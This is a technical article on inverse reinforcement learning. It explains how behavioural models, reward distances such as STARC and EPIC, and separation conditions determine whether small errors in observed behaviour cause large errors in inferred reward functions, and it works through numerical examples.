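# How small changes in observed behaviour affect inferred reward functions, and which behavioural models are robust to them

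## Inferring what an agent wants from what it does

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to work out what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and infers a reward function. Biologists have used it to study animals, and engineers use it for tasks such as scrambling an egg, where nobody knows how to write a suitable reward by hand. Economists use a closely related method called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields arrived at nearly the same equations from separate starting points.

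Inferring a reward function from behaviour requires an assumption about how wants lead to actions, and no simple assumption is exactly true of people. Records of behaviour are never exact either. It therefore matters a good deal whether a small discrepancy in behaviour produces a small or large error in the inferred reward.

### The decision process

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a transition function τ that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution μ₀ over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s.

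An agent that moves through the process collects a return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The value function V^π(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s if it follows π. The Q-function is the same quantity for an agent that takes a particular action first and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′)]

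where S′ is the random next state. V* and Q* stand for these functions when the agent acts as well as possible.

A minimal example has one state and three actions, all of which lead back to that state. The actions give rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The optimal policy always takes the first action, for a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so V* is 10. Each action's Q*-value is its immediate reward plus γV* = 9, which gives 10, 9 and 8.

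### The inference problem

Suppose the agent has a true reward function R*, and some process g turns it into the policy π = g(R*). The learner sees π but knows neither R* nor g. It assumes a behavioural model f, a function that says which policy an agent with a given reward follows, and returns a reward R_h that would have produced the same policy under that model:

f(R_h) = g(R*)

This formulation, from Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes a learner with unlimited data. The model is misspecified when f and g differ. Even when they agree, several rewards may satisfy the equation, and the learner's algorithm determines which one it returns.

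Whether R_h must resemble R* depends on what R_h is for. In imitation learning, the reward is only a means of reproducing behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward function, although it may never recover that function. Inferring a reward can still help an imitator in situations the expert never faced. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to cross a city by copying an expert's routes and has nothing to copy at an intersection the expert never visited.

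Learning an agent's values takes more than matching its behaviour. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate has varied so little that past purchases give no direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences and used them to compute what the owners would do under other tax rates. Such a forecast goes wrong if the estimated preferences are wrong, however well the model fits the old data.

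### Three standard models of behaviour

Most algorithms rely on one of three behavioural models. Under the optimality model, the demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q*-value and chooses among tied actions with equal probability.

The Boltzmann-rational model allows for mistakes, and makes costly ones rarer than cheap ones:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′. The inverse temperature β sets how reliable the demonstrator is. Choices are almost random when β is near zero and almost optimal when it is large.

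In the maximum causal entropy model the demonstrator is not trying and failing to be optimal. It has a different aim, which is to maximise

E[Σ γᵗ(R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + αH(π(s_t)))]

where H is the entropy (randomness) of the choice of action and α is its weight. "Causal" means that the entropy at each step depends only on what the agent knows by then. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends this version for environments with random transitions, because ordinary entropy would also count the randomness of the environment. The policy that results has the Boltzmann form with a "soft" Q-function in place of Q*:

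Q_soft(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γα log Σ exp(Q_soft(S′, a′)/α)]

π(a|s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q_soft(s, a′)/α)

For the three-action example, with β = 1 and α = 1, the models give these policies:

| Model | Values of the three actions | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | 10, 9, 8 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 10, 9, 8 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 13.67, 12.67, 11.67 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |

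The soft values are higher because they include a bonus for all future randomness. But with a single state, the future is worth the same whatever the agent does now, so it adds the same amount to every action's value and cancels out of the formula. The formula depends only on the differences between the actions' values, which are 1 in both rows.

With more states, future value no longer cancels. Suppose one action leads to a room where both actions give a reward of 1, another leads to a room where one action gives 1 and the other gives 0, and there is no reward after that. A Boltzmann-rational agent is indifferent between the rooms, because Q* is calculated assuming optimal choices afterwards. A maximum-entropy agent with α = 1 and γ = 0.9 picks the first room with probability 0.585, because it can act randomly there without losing reward. Skalse and Abate give an everyday example in which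 a traveller may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, because missing a train has worse consequences on the faster route.

### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour alone

Some changes to a reward function make no difference to the policy, and no amount of watching will reveal them. Ng, Harada and Russell described one family in 1999 under the name potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and set

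R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent moves between two places, home and work, with Φ(home) = 0, Φ(work) = 10 and γ = 0.9. Shaping adds 9 to the reward for going to work, subtracts 10 for going home, subtracts 1 for each step the agent stays at work, and adds nothing for staying at home. An agent that goes to work and comes straight back gains 9, then loses 10 one step later, which is discounted to 9. If it stays at work, it loses 1 at every later step, and the discounted losses also total 9. The shaping rewards sum to zero for every plan that begins at home. In general, shaping changes the return of every plan from state s by the same amount, −Φ(s), so it never changes which action is better. With only one state, shaping adds a constant to every reward, so Φ = −10 turns the rewards (1, 0, −1) into (2, 1, 0).

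*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) added S′-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible next states while keeping the expected reward fixed. If an action leads to state x with probability 0.8 and to state y with probability 0.2, a reward of 1 for both states has the same expectation as a reward of 0 for x and 5 for y. Rewards on transitions that never happen can take any value.

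Skalse and colleagues proved that these two changes, alone or combined, are the only changes to a reward that leave the Boltzmann-rational policy the same, and that the same is true of the maximum causal entropy policy. The difference between two rewards related in this way is a trivial reward, meaning one under which all policies are equally good.

So an exactly observed policy from either noisy model reveals the gaps between the actions' Q-values, but not their overall level. The gap between two actions' Q-values is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, divided by β. In the example, log(0.665/0.245) and log(0.245/0.090) are both 1. Rawat and Rust note that the logarithm of the policy, used as a reward, always fits the observed behaviour perfectly. Here that reward is (−0.41, −1.41, −2.41), which is the true reward with 1.41 subtracted from each value.

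This leftover ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. A learner with the right noisy model and perfect data therefore recovers the full ranking of policies, so its error is zero under the STARC distance, which measures how differently two rewards rank policies. It must know β to recover the scale of the rewards as well, because rewards of (2, 0, −2) with β = 1 give the same probabilities (0.867, 0.117 and 0.016) as the original rewards with β = 2.

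The ambiguity can matter in a new environment. If x and y become equally likely, the reward of 1 in either case still has an expected value of 1, but the pair 0 and 5 now has an expected value of 2.5. Skalse and colleagues showed that wherever the transition probabilities change, redistribution can give the learnt reward any expected value. Rawat and Rust, however, cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that if a reward does not depend on the next state, observing a maximum-entropy agent in two sufficiently different environments determines it up to a constant.

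An optimal demonstrator reveals much less. The policy (1, 0, 0) is optimal for the rewards (1, 0, −1), but also for (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0.99, −500), so the learner finds out only which action is best. Skalse and Abate also show that every environment, except those with one state and two actions, has a pair of reward functions with the same optimal actions but different rankings of policies.

In the noisy models, a demonstrator who makes mistakes is more informative than one who makes none, because the frequency of a mistake measures how much value it loses. This also makes the inference delicate, because the learner treats the difference between 0.245 and 0.090 as precise information about value. If those frequencies arose in some other way, the inferred values are wrong.

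### Where small errors in the policy come from

Limited data is the most obvious source of error. In 100 choices, the third action should appear about 9 times, but 5 would not be surprising. If the counts are 70, 25 and 5, each estimated probability is within about 0.04 of its true value, but the inferred reward gap between the second and third actions rises from 1 to 1.6.

Demonstrators also make mistakes. One who always means to take the best of three actions but picks at random 3% of the time will take them with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. No reward produces that policy under the optimality model, so a learner that assumes optimality cannot return one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 does return a reward, but it wrongly infers that the best action leads by 4.6 and that the other two are equally good.

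Biases, unlike slips, push behaviour in a consistent direction. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted planner in a grid that heads for a reward at the bottom because the one at the top is beyond its planning horizon. A learner that assumes the planner is Boltzmann-rational infers that the bottom reward cannot be much smaller than the top one.

Inference may also go wrong because the records are incomplete. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, the standard method may infer that B is the better treatment and that 25% of the doctors are choosing badly.

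More data reduces only the sampling error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) therefore separates error in estimating the policy from behavioural misspecification, where the observed policy did not come from the assumed model. The learner cannot tell the two apart, because in both cases it sees a policy that differs from the one f predicts for the true reward.

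### How the question arose

Ng and Russell set out the inference problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed optimal behaviour and were mainly concerned that many different rewards make the same policy optimal, which they called degeneracy. They also considered learning from a finite set of trajectories, but the effect of a wrong behavioural model got little theoretical attention for another two decades.

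Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a model of human behaviour has to be for reward inference. They found that small biases chosen by an adversary can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but that under some further assumptions the error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which departures from each standard behavioural model leave the optimal policies, or the whole ranking of policies, unchanged. Their test was all or nothing, so a slightly wrong reward failed just as a reversed one did. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced this test with a measure of distance between rewards and concluded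 that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

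## How to measure the error in an inferred reward

Whether a small change in behaviour causes a large error in the inferred reward depends partly on how we measure the error. A reward function is a list of numbers, one for each transition, so an obvious measure is Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the true and inferred rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan used this measure.

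Euclidean distance is a poor guide to how differently two rewards rank policies. In the three-action example, with R = (1, 0, −1), the reward 100R ranks all policies the same way R does, but the distance between them is about 140. The rewards 0.01R and −0.01R rank all policies in opposite orders, but the distance between them is only about 0.028.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that evaluating a learnt reward on a test set measures its accuracy only on similar data, and optimising the reward usually leads to situations unlike those in the test set. Another check is to train an agent on the learnt reward and score it under the true one, but this takes a lot of computation, and a bad score might be due to the training rather than the learnt reward.

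### The STARC distance

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between reward functions. These distances first remove the differences that do not affect the ranking of policies, then compare what is left. Skalse and Abate use one member of the family, which takes three steps to calculate.

The first step removes the trivial part of each reward R, which is the part that potential shaping and S′-redistribution can alter without changing how R ranks policies. These transformations can turn R into many other rewards, and exactly one of them, the canonical reward c(R), is closest to zero. Geometrically, subtracting the trivial part is an orthogonal projection, and c(R) is what remains.

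In the three-action example, the trivial rewards are those that give every action the same value, so the projection subtracts the average. Both (2, 1, 0) and (1001, 1000, 999) become (1, 0, −1). In the earlier redistribution example, an action leads to state x with probability 0.8 and to state y with probability 0.2. If we ignore shaping, the projection replaces both (1, 1) and (0, 5) with the smallest pair that has the same expected value, which is about (1.18, 0.29).

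The length of c(R), meaning its Euclidean distance from zero, measures how much the choice of policy matters. For R = (1, 0, −1), the length is 1.41, and the best policy earns 20 more than the worst in total discounted reward. Multiplying R by 0.01 reduces the length to 0.0141 and the gap between the best and worst policies to 0.2. In any given environment, the length of c(R) and this gap stay within constant factors of each other. The length of R itself can be very different. The reward (1001, 1000, 999) has a length of 1,732, but the gap is the same as for (1, 0, −1).

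The second step divides c(R) by its length, so that R and 100R become identical. A trivial reward has a canonical reward of zero, which stays at zero. The third step takes half the Euclidean distance between the two results:

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖

The rewards (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0) both already average zero and have length 1.41, so scaling them to length 1 gives (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (0.71, −0.71, 0). The difference is (0, 0.71, −0.71), which has length 1, and the distance is half of that, 0.5. For a reward and its negative, the scaled versions point in opposite directions and are 2 apart, so the distance is 1. In general, if the angle between two canonical rewards is θ, the distance is sin(θ/2).

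| Reward compared with (1, 0, −1) | Angle | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0° | 0 |
| (1, 0.99, −500) | 30° | 0.26 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 60° | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 0) | none | 0.5 |
| (−1, 2, −1) | 90° | 0.71 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | 180° | 1 |

The first three rewards in the table have the same best action as (1, 0, −1), but their distances from it range from 0 to 0.5 because the STARC distance depends on how a reward ranks all policies, not just which one is best.

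Skalse and Abate describe rewards about 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal (at right angles), but by their formula, orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.5 is still a serious error, given the losses it can cause.

### Distance and regret

The reason to use STARC is its connection to regret. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward R₁, and J₂(π) its expected return under the learnt reward R₂. If someone switches from π₁ to π₂ because π₂ does at least as well under R₂, the regret of the switch is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂).

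A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all pairs of rewards and all such switches,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

The term in brackets is the gap between the best and worst policies under R₁, so soundness puts an upper bound on the share of the available value that a switch can lose. A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for every pair of rewards, at least one such switch has

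J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

Completeness also requires that any two trivial rewards have distance 0. If a distance is sound, a small value guarantees low worst-case regret, and if it is also complete, the converse holds. Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance is both sound and complete.

The rewards (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0) show how much return can be lost when the distance is 0.5. Let π₁ toss a fair coin between the first two actions, and let π₂ always take the third. Under the second reward both policies average 0, so it gives no reason to avoid switching from π₁ to π₂. Under the first, the switch lowers the total return from 5 to −10, a loss of 15 out of a possible 20. This 75% loss is the largest from any switch that doesn't lower the return under the second reward. Switching to the optimal policy for the second reward would lose nothing, because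 that policy is also optimal for the first.

The proof of soundness starts from the fact that if two rewards differ by at most x on every transition, the returns of any policy under them differ by at most x/(1 − γ). So if the scaled rewards are close, every policy has similar returns under both, and a policy that is better than another under one reward cannot be much worse than it under the other.

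Completeness follows from a geometric argument. We can describe a policy by a vector of how often it uses each transition, with later uses counting for less. The policy's return is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward for its transition. Each reward therefore defines a direction in the space of these vectors. If two rewards define different directions, some policies have equal returns under one reward but different returns under the other, like the coin-tosser and the policy that always takes the third action.

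Skalse and colleagues also proved that any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. If d₁ and d₂ are two such distances, the worst-case regret, as a share of the range, is at least L₁d₁ because d₁ is complete and at most U₂d₂ because d₂ is sound. So d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)d₂, and swapping d₁ and d₂ gives the bound in the other direction.

This theorem justifies working with whichever sound and complete distance is convenient, because if the error goes to zero under one, it goes to zero under all of them. The size of the error can still differ a good deal between distances. If U₂ were 10 and L₁ were 0.1, two rewards 0.01 apart under d₂ could be as much as 1 apart under d₁. The constants depend on the environment, and the theorem does not guarantee that they are small.

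The theorem concerns regret in one fixed environment, over every possible switch between policies. It measures that regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst achievable returns. Someone who cares only about the final policy, or about the absolute size of the loss, needs a different measure. Skalse and Abate call their distance the "right" way to compare rewards, but they also describe STARC distances as "quite strong" and suggest that other measures might allow weaker guarantees.

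### EPIC and DARD

The most widely used alternative is older. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It starts by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, S′ and A are random states and actions drawn from distributions chosen in advance. The averages cancel any potential shaping. EPIC then takes the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards. This is equivalent to scaling the adjusted rewards to length one and halving the distance between them, with some transitions weighted more than others. EPIC therefore differs from STARC mainly in the first step.

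EPIC does not use the environment's transition probabilities, so it can compare rewards without committing to an environment. Gleave and colleagues found that the EPIC distance between a learnt reward and the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learnt reward would do, even in unseen environments. But EPIC cannot remove redistribution, because redistribution depends on the transition probabilities.

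If an action leads to x with probability 0.8 and to y with probability 0.2, adding 1,000 to the reward for x and subtracting 4,000 from the reward for y leaves the expected reward unchanged. Subtracting 1,000 from the reward for x and adding 4,000 to the reward for y also leaves it unchanged. If the original rewards are small, the two altered versions are almost perfect opposites under EPIC, although they rank all policies identically and all three standard behavioural models give the same policy for both. Skalse and Abate proved that, starting from any reward, redistribution alone can produce two rewards whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1.

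That makes EPIC unusable for studying robustness in inverse reinforcement learning. Even with the correct behavioural model and unlimited data, a learner could return one altered reward when the other was the true one, and its error under EPIC would be close to the maximum.

The EPIC distance can also be far too low. Adding the same large redistribution to both R and −R makes the shared part dominate the comparison, so the distance is close to 0 even though the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. EPIC gives a bound on regret, but the bound is proportional to the length of the whole reward, including parts that have no effect on any policy.

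Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) objected in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that EPIC evaluates learnt rewards outside their training distribution, where the rewards are inaccurate. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses the environment's transition probabilities to average out the shaping. It still does not remove redistribution, and the paper gives no regret bound for DARD.

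Impossible transitions can also affect DARD. Skalse and colleagues give the example of three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two rewards that are zero on every possible transition make all policies equally good, but the DARD distance between them can be positive if they differ on the impossible transitions.

In random environments, the practical differences are smaller than these examples suggest. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and measured the regret from optimising one reward in place of the other. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. EPIC is therefore a reasonable rough indicator for typical pairs of rewards, but it fails on the unusual pairs that a guarantee must also cover.

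STARC distances are harder to estimate in large environments. In Reacher, a simulated control task with continuous states, the same researchers used sampling to estimate the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it. Their estimate was 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the true distance is 0. For a reward and its negative, they estimated 0.85 instead of the correct 1. The estimates ranked the comparison rewards correctly, but the values were unreliable.

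More recent work has focused on this practical side. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) considers datasets that cover only a small part of the environment. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that can move only to neighbouring squares will experience fewer than 400 of them. EPIC and DARD both require averages over transitions that may be missing from the data. The STARC distances that did best in the random environments require value functions, which take a lot of computation.

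Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, adds further averages to cope with missing transitions. In their experiments, it was better than the earlier methods for identifying when two inferred rewards came from the same agent. However, they define equivalent rewards in terms of potential shaping and leave out redistribution, so their distance does not replace STARC in a theory of robustness.

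### When little is at stake

The main objection to STARC is that its second step, scaling to length one, removes information about how much is at stake. If an agent's reward is 0.01R, its best and worst policies differ by only 0.2 in expected return. A learner that infers −0.01R has the agent's preferences backwards, but acting on that mistake loses at most 0.2. The STARC distance is still 1, the same as if the true reward were R and the learner had inferred −R, where the loss could be 20.

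Such agents also behave almost identically. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, the reward 0.01R gives probabilities of 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330, and −0.01R gives the same numbers in reverse. A change of less than 0.01 in each probability can therefore produce the largest possible error. Skalse and Abate use pairs like this one to prove their negative theorem about continuous behavioural models, but they concede that the example is "not too concerning by itself", because rewards so close to zero are unlikely.

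Supporters of scaling reply that the size of a loss means little unless we know how much could have been lost. Skalse and colleagues consider a loss of ε when the gap between the best and worst policies is barely larger than ε. A policy with that loss is nearly as bad as the worst one, however small ε is.

This reply is strongest when β is unknown, because then we cannot infer the size of the reward from behaviour. If β is known, the near-uniform probabilities are evidence that the agent is nearly indifferent, and scaling discards that evidence. Anyone who has to weigh one person's wants against another's, or against the resources needed to satisfy them, needs that evidence and would do better to measure regret in the units of the reward.

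The objection applies only when little is at stake anywhere in the environment, because scaling acts on the reward function as a whole. Suppose four actions have rewards (10, 0.01, −0.01, −10), and the learner infers (10, −0.01, 0.01, −10). The learner has reversed the two middle actions, but the agent is nearly indifferent between them, and the STARC distance is only 0.001.

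## What robustness to a small change in policy means

If the demonstrator behaves almost as a behavioural model predicts, we want the learner to infer almost the right reward, as measured by a distance between rewards. Skalse and Abate define this robustness first for one assumed model and one true model, and then for every true model close to the assumed one.

Their definitions refer to an admissible reward set, which contains the true reward and every reward the learner could return. It may contain all reward functions, or only some of them if, for example, we know that the reward depends only on the state.

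### Robustness to one wrong model

Let f again be the assumed model and g the true one, and let d be a distance between rewards, such as STARC. Then f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold for all admissible rewards R₁ and R₂:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
3. Every policy that g produces is a policy that f can also produce.
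4. f and g are not the same function.

Condition 1 is the guarantee we want, where R₂ is the true reward and R₁ is the reward the learner infers. It covers every R₁ that fits the observed policy, because the definition assumes nothing about how the learner chooses among them. An algorithm that picked a reward in the middle of those that fit could do better, but Skalse and Abate show that the gain is limited. If two rewards 2ε apart give the same policy, the reward that any algorithm infers from it must be at least ε away from one of them.

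The reason for condition 2 is less obvious, since it concerns data from f, and the demonstrator follows g. Suppose R₁ is close to R₂, and R₃ is close to R₄, but R₂ and R₃ are far apart. The two models produce these policies:

| True reward | Policy under f | Policy under g |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ | π₁ | π₁ |
| R₂ | π₂ | π₁ |
| R₃ | π₂ | π₃ |
| R₄ | π₃ | π₃ |

If a learner assumes f, it does well on data from g. It infers R₁ from π₁, which is close to the truth whether the true reward is R₁ or R₂, and it infers R₄ from π₃. On data from f it can fail badly, because π₂ fits both R₂ and R₃. The learner succeeds with the wrong model only because g never produces π₂, the one policy that is ambiguous under f. Skalse and Abate don't want to count this as robustness, so they also require the learner to be accurate when its model is correct.

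Condition 3 rules out demonstrators whose behaviour is impossible under f. For example, the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 are impossible under the optimality model. A learner's response to such data depends on its implementation. Condition 4 is only a matter of wording, since a correct model is not misspecified. With ε = 0 and the STARC distance, the definition becomes the all-or-nothing test of policy rankings that Skalse and Abate used in 2023.

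Under the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models, two rewards that produce the same policy have STARC distance 0. Skalse and Abate proved that such a model f is therefore ε-robust to misspecification with g exactly when g differs from f and g(R) = f(t(R)) for some t that replaces each reward with one at most ε away. This means the demonstrator must act exactly as the model predicts for a slightly different reward. If f is robust to misspecification with g, t(R) can be any reward that the learner could return on seeing g(R). Conversely, a learner that sees f(t(R)) returns a reward at distance 0 from t(R), and so at most ε from R.

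When ε is above zero, the wrong model can give a better guarantee than the right one, and f can be robust to misspecification with g when g is not robust to misspecification with f. Suppose rewards A and B are 2ε apart and reward M is halfway between them. The true model g maps all three to the policy π, while f maps each to a different policy, with f(M) = π. A learner that sees π and assumes f infers M, which is at most ε from the true reward. A learner that assumes g might infer B when the true reward is A, an error of 2ε. Skalse and Abate call this "somewhat pathological" and show that the error from assuming g can't be any larger, because if f is ε-robust to misspecification with g, any two rewards with the same policy under g are at most 2ε apart.

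### Robustness to every nearby model

We also need a distance between policies, and for now we use the Euclidean distance between their action probabilities. A δ-perturbation of f is a different model g whose policy is within δ of f's policy for every admissible reward. The model f is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if it is ε-robust to misspecification with every δ-perturbation g that produces only policies f can produce.

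This covers any kind of misspecification that always changes the policy by a small amount, whether it comes from bias, carelessness or a limited sample. But it quantifies over a huge collection of models, so nobody could check it case by case. Skalse and Abate replace it with a condition on f alone. They call f ε/δ-separating if any two admissible rewards more than ε apart have policies more than δ apart:

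d(R₁, R₂) > ε implies d_Π(f(R₁), f(R₂)) > δ

where d_Π is the distance between policies. Equivalently, if two policies are within δ of each other, their rewards are within ε.

Suppose the only admissible rewards in the three-action example are (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0), whose STARC distance is 0.5. The Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 gives them the policies (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and (0.665, 0.090, 0.245), which are 0.22 apart. With ε = 0.1, the model is separating for δ = 0.2 but not for δ = 0.25.

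Skalse and Abate's theorem is that f is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if and only if it is ε/δ-separating.

To prove that separation gives robustness, let g be a δ-perturbation that produces only policies f can produce. Let R* be the true reward and R_h the reward the learner infers, so f(R_h) = g(R*). Since g is a δ-perturbation, g(R*) is within δ of f(R*), and so is f(R_h). If R_h and R* were more than ε apart, then by separation f(R_h) and f(R*) would be more than δ apart. So R_h is within ε of R*. Likewise, two rewards with the same policy under f are within ε of each other, because their policies are 0 apart. The remaining two conditions hold by assumption.

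For the converse, suppose f is not separating. Then there are rewards R₁ and R₂ that are more than ε apart but whose policies, f(R₁) and f(R₂), are within δ of each other. Define g by swapping these two policies, so that g(R₁) = f(R₂) and g(R₂) = f(R₁), and let g agree with f on every other reward. Then g and f differ by at most δ on every reward, and every policy that g produces is one that f can also produce. But when R₁ is the true reward, the learner receives f(R₂) and can return R₂, which is wrong by more than ε.

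In the example with δ = 0.25, the swap describes a demonstrator whose reward function is (1, 0, −1) but who takes the second action 9% of the time and the third 24.5% of the time. The learner infers (1, −1, 0), which reverses the order of those two actions.

### Two rewards with the same policy

If f(R₁) and f(R₂) are the same policy, the swap does nothing, so g is f, which does not count as a perturbation of itself. Skalse and Abate assert that the swapped model is a δ-perturbation without considering this possibility, and they repeat the argument unchanged in their longer article.

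The requirement of accuracy under the correct model is usually enough to establish the converse. If R₁ and R₂ are more than ε apart and have the same policy under f, they violate that requirement. The requirement concerns only f, so f is then not ε-robust to misspecification with any g. If at least one δ-perturbation of f produces only policies that f can produce, f is therefore not robust to that perturbation, and the converse holds.

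If no such perturbation exists, f is vacuously robust. This happens when no two different policies that f can produce are within δ of each other.

The optimality model is a case of this kind. With one state and three actions, it can produce only seven policies: always take one particular action (three policies), toss a fair coin between two (three more), or choose among all three with equal probability. The closest pair is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and (½, ½, 0), at a distance of

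√((1/6)² + (1/6)² + (1/3)²) ≈ 0.41

For δ = 0.3 there are no perturbations to consider, so the model is vacuously ε-robust for every ε, including 0. But it is far from separating. The rewards (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0) both give the policy (1, 0, 0), although they are 0.5 apart. The canonical rewards that make the first action best fill a 120° sector, so two rewards with this policy can be almost sin(60°) ≈ 0.87 apart.

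At δ = 0.45, perturbations appear. For instance, a demonstrator who is indifferent between all three actions might avoid the third and choose between the other two with equal probability. The model is then no longer robust for any ε below 0.87, although its ability to tell rewards apart has not changed. The same thing happens in any finite environment, because the optimality model produces only finitely many policies, so there is a smallest distance between two different ones.

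The theorem needs a small correction. A model is ε/δ-separating exactly when it is ε-robust to δ-perturbation and any two rewards that produce the same policy are within ε of each other. The original theorem omits the second condition, but that condition always holds for the two noisy models under STARC, so the theorem is correct for them. For the optimality model, separation is the better test.

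### Continuity of the inverse

A model is continuous if small changes in the reward cause small changes in the policy. Separation is about the opposite direction, from policies to rewards, and a model can have either property without the other.

Suppose the admissible rewards differ only in a number between 0 and 1, with distance |x − y| between rewards x and y, and the agent takes the first of two actions with probability p. We measure the distance between policies by the difference in p. If p = 0.5 + 0.001x, the model is continuous but useless for inference, because an error of 0.001 in p can change the inferred x from 0 to 1. Now let p = 0.4x when x is below 0.5, and p = 0.4x + 0.6 otherwise. This model is discontinuous, since p jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at x = 0.5. But the values of p for rewards x and y always differ by at least 0.4|x − y|, so an error of 0.04 in p changes the inferred x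 by at most 0.1. The jump makes rewards on either side of 0.5 easier to tell apart.

Skalse and Abate describe separation as a continuity condition on the inverse of f. Each pair of values for ε and δ gives one instance of this condition. If for every ε > 0 some δ > 0 makes f separating, then the inverse is uniformly continuous, meaning that for each ε the same δ works everywhere.

Separation is also a global property, so checking only rewards close to the true one does not establish it. Suppose one doctor rarely prescribes a drug because it is expensive, and another rarely prescribes it because of its side effects. A slight change in how much either doctor cares about cost or side effects might clearly change how often they prescribe it. A researcher who compared each doctor only with doctors who have similar motives would conclude that motives can be inferred very well from prescriptions.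 But if the first doctor prescribes the drug to 5% of patients and the second to 6%, a small error in the records can lead a learner to confuse two quite different motives.

The guarantee fails if the admissible set contains even one such pair. The pair may be one that nobody expects to encounter, which is why Skalse and Abate define everything relative to a set that we can restrict. They also describe a probabilistic version. If the true reward lies in some set with probability 0.95, the learner returns only rewards from that set, and f is ε-robust to misspecification with g on that set, then the error is at most ε with probability at least 0.95.

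### Policies the model cannot produce

The definition of robustness to perturbation ignores any g that produces policies f cannot produce, but policies estimated from real data are often of this kind. If the Boltzmann-rational agent with action probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 makes ten choices, there is a 39% chance that it never takes the third action. The estimated probability of that action is then 0, which no reward can produce under the model. Such impossible estimates are more common when the set of admissible rewards is smaller, because fewer rewards produce fewer policies. With only two admissible rewards, practically every estimated policy is impossible under the model.

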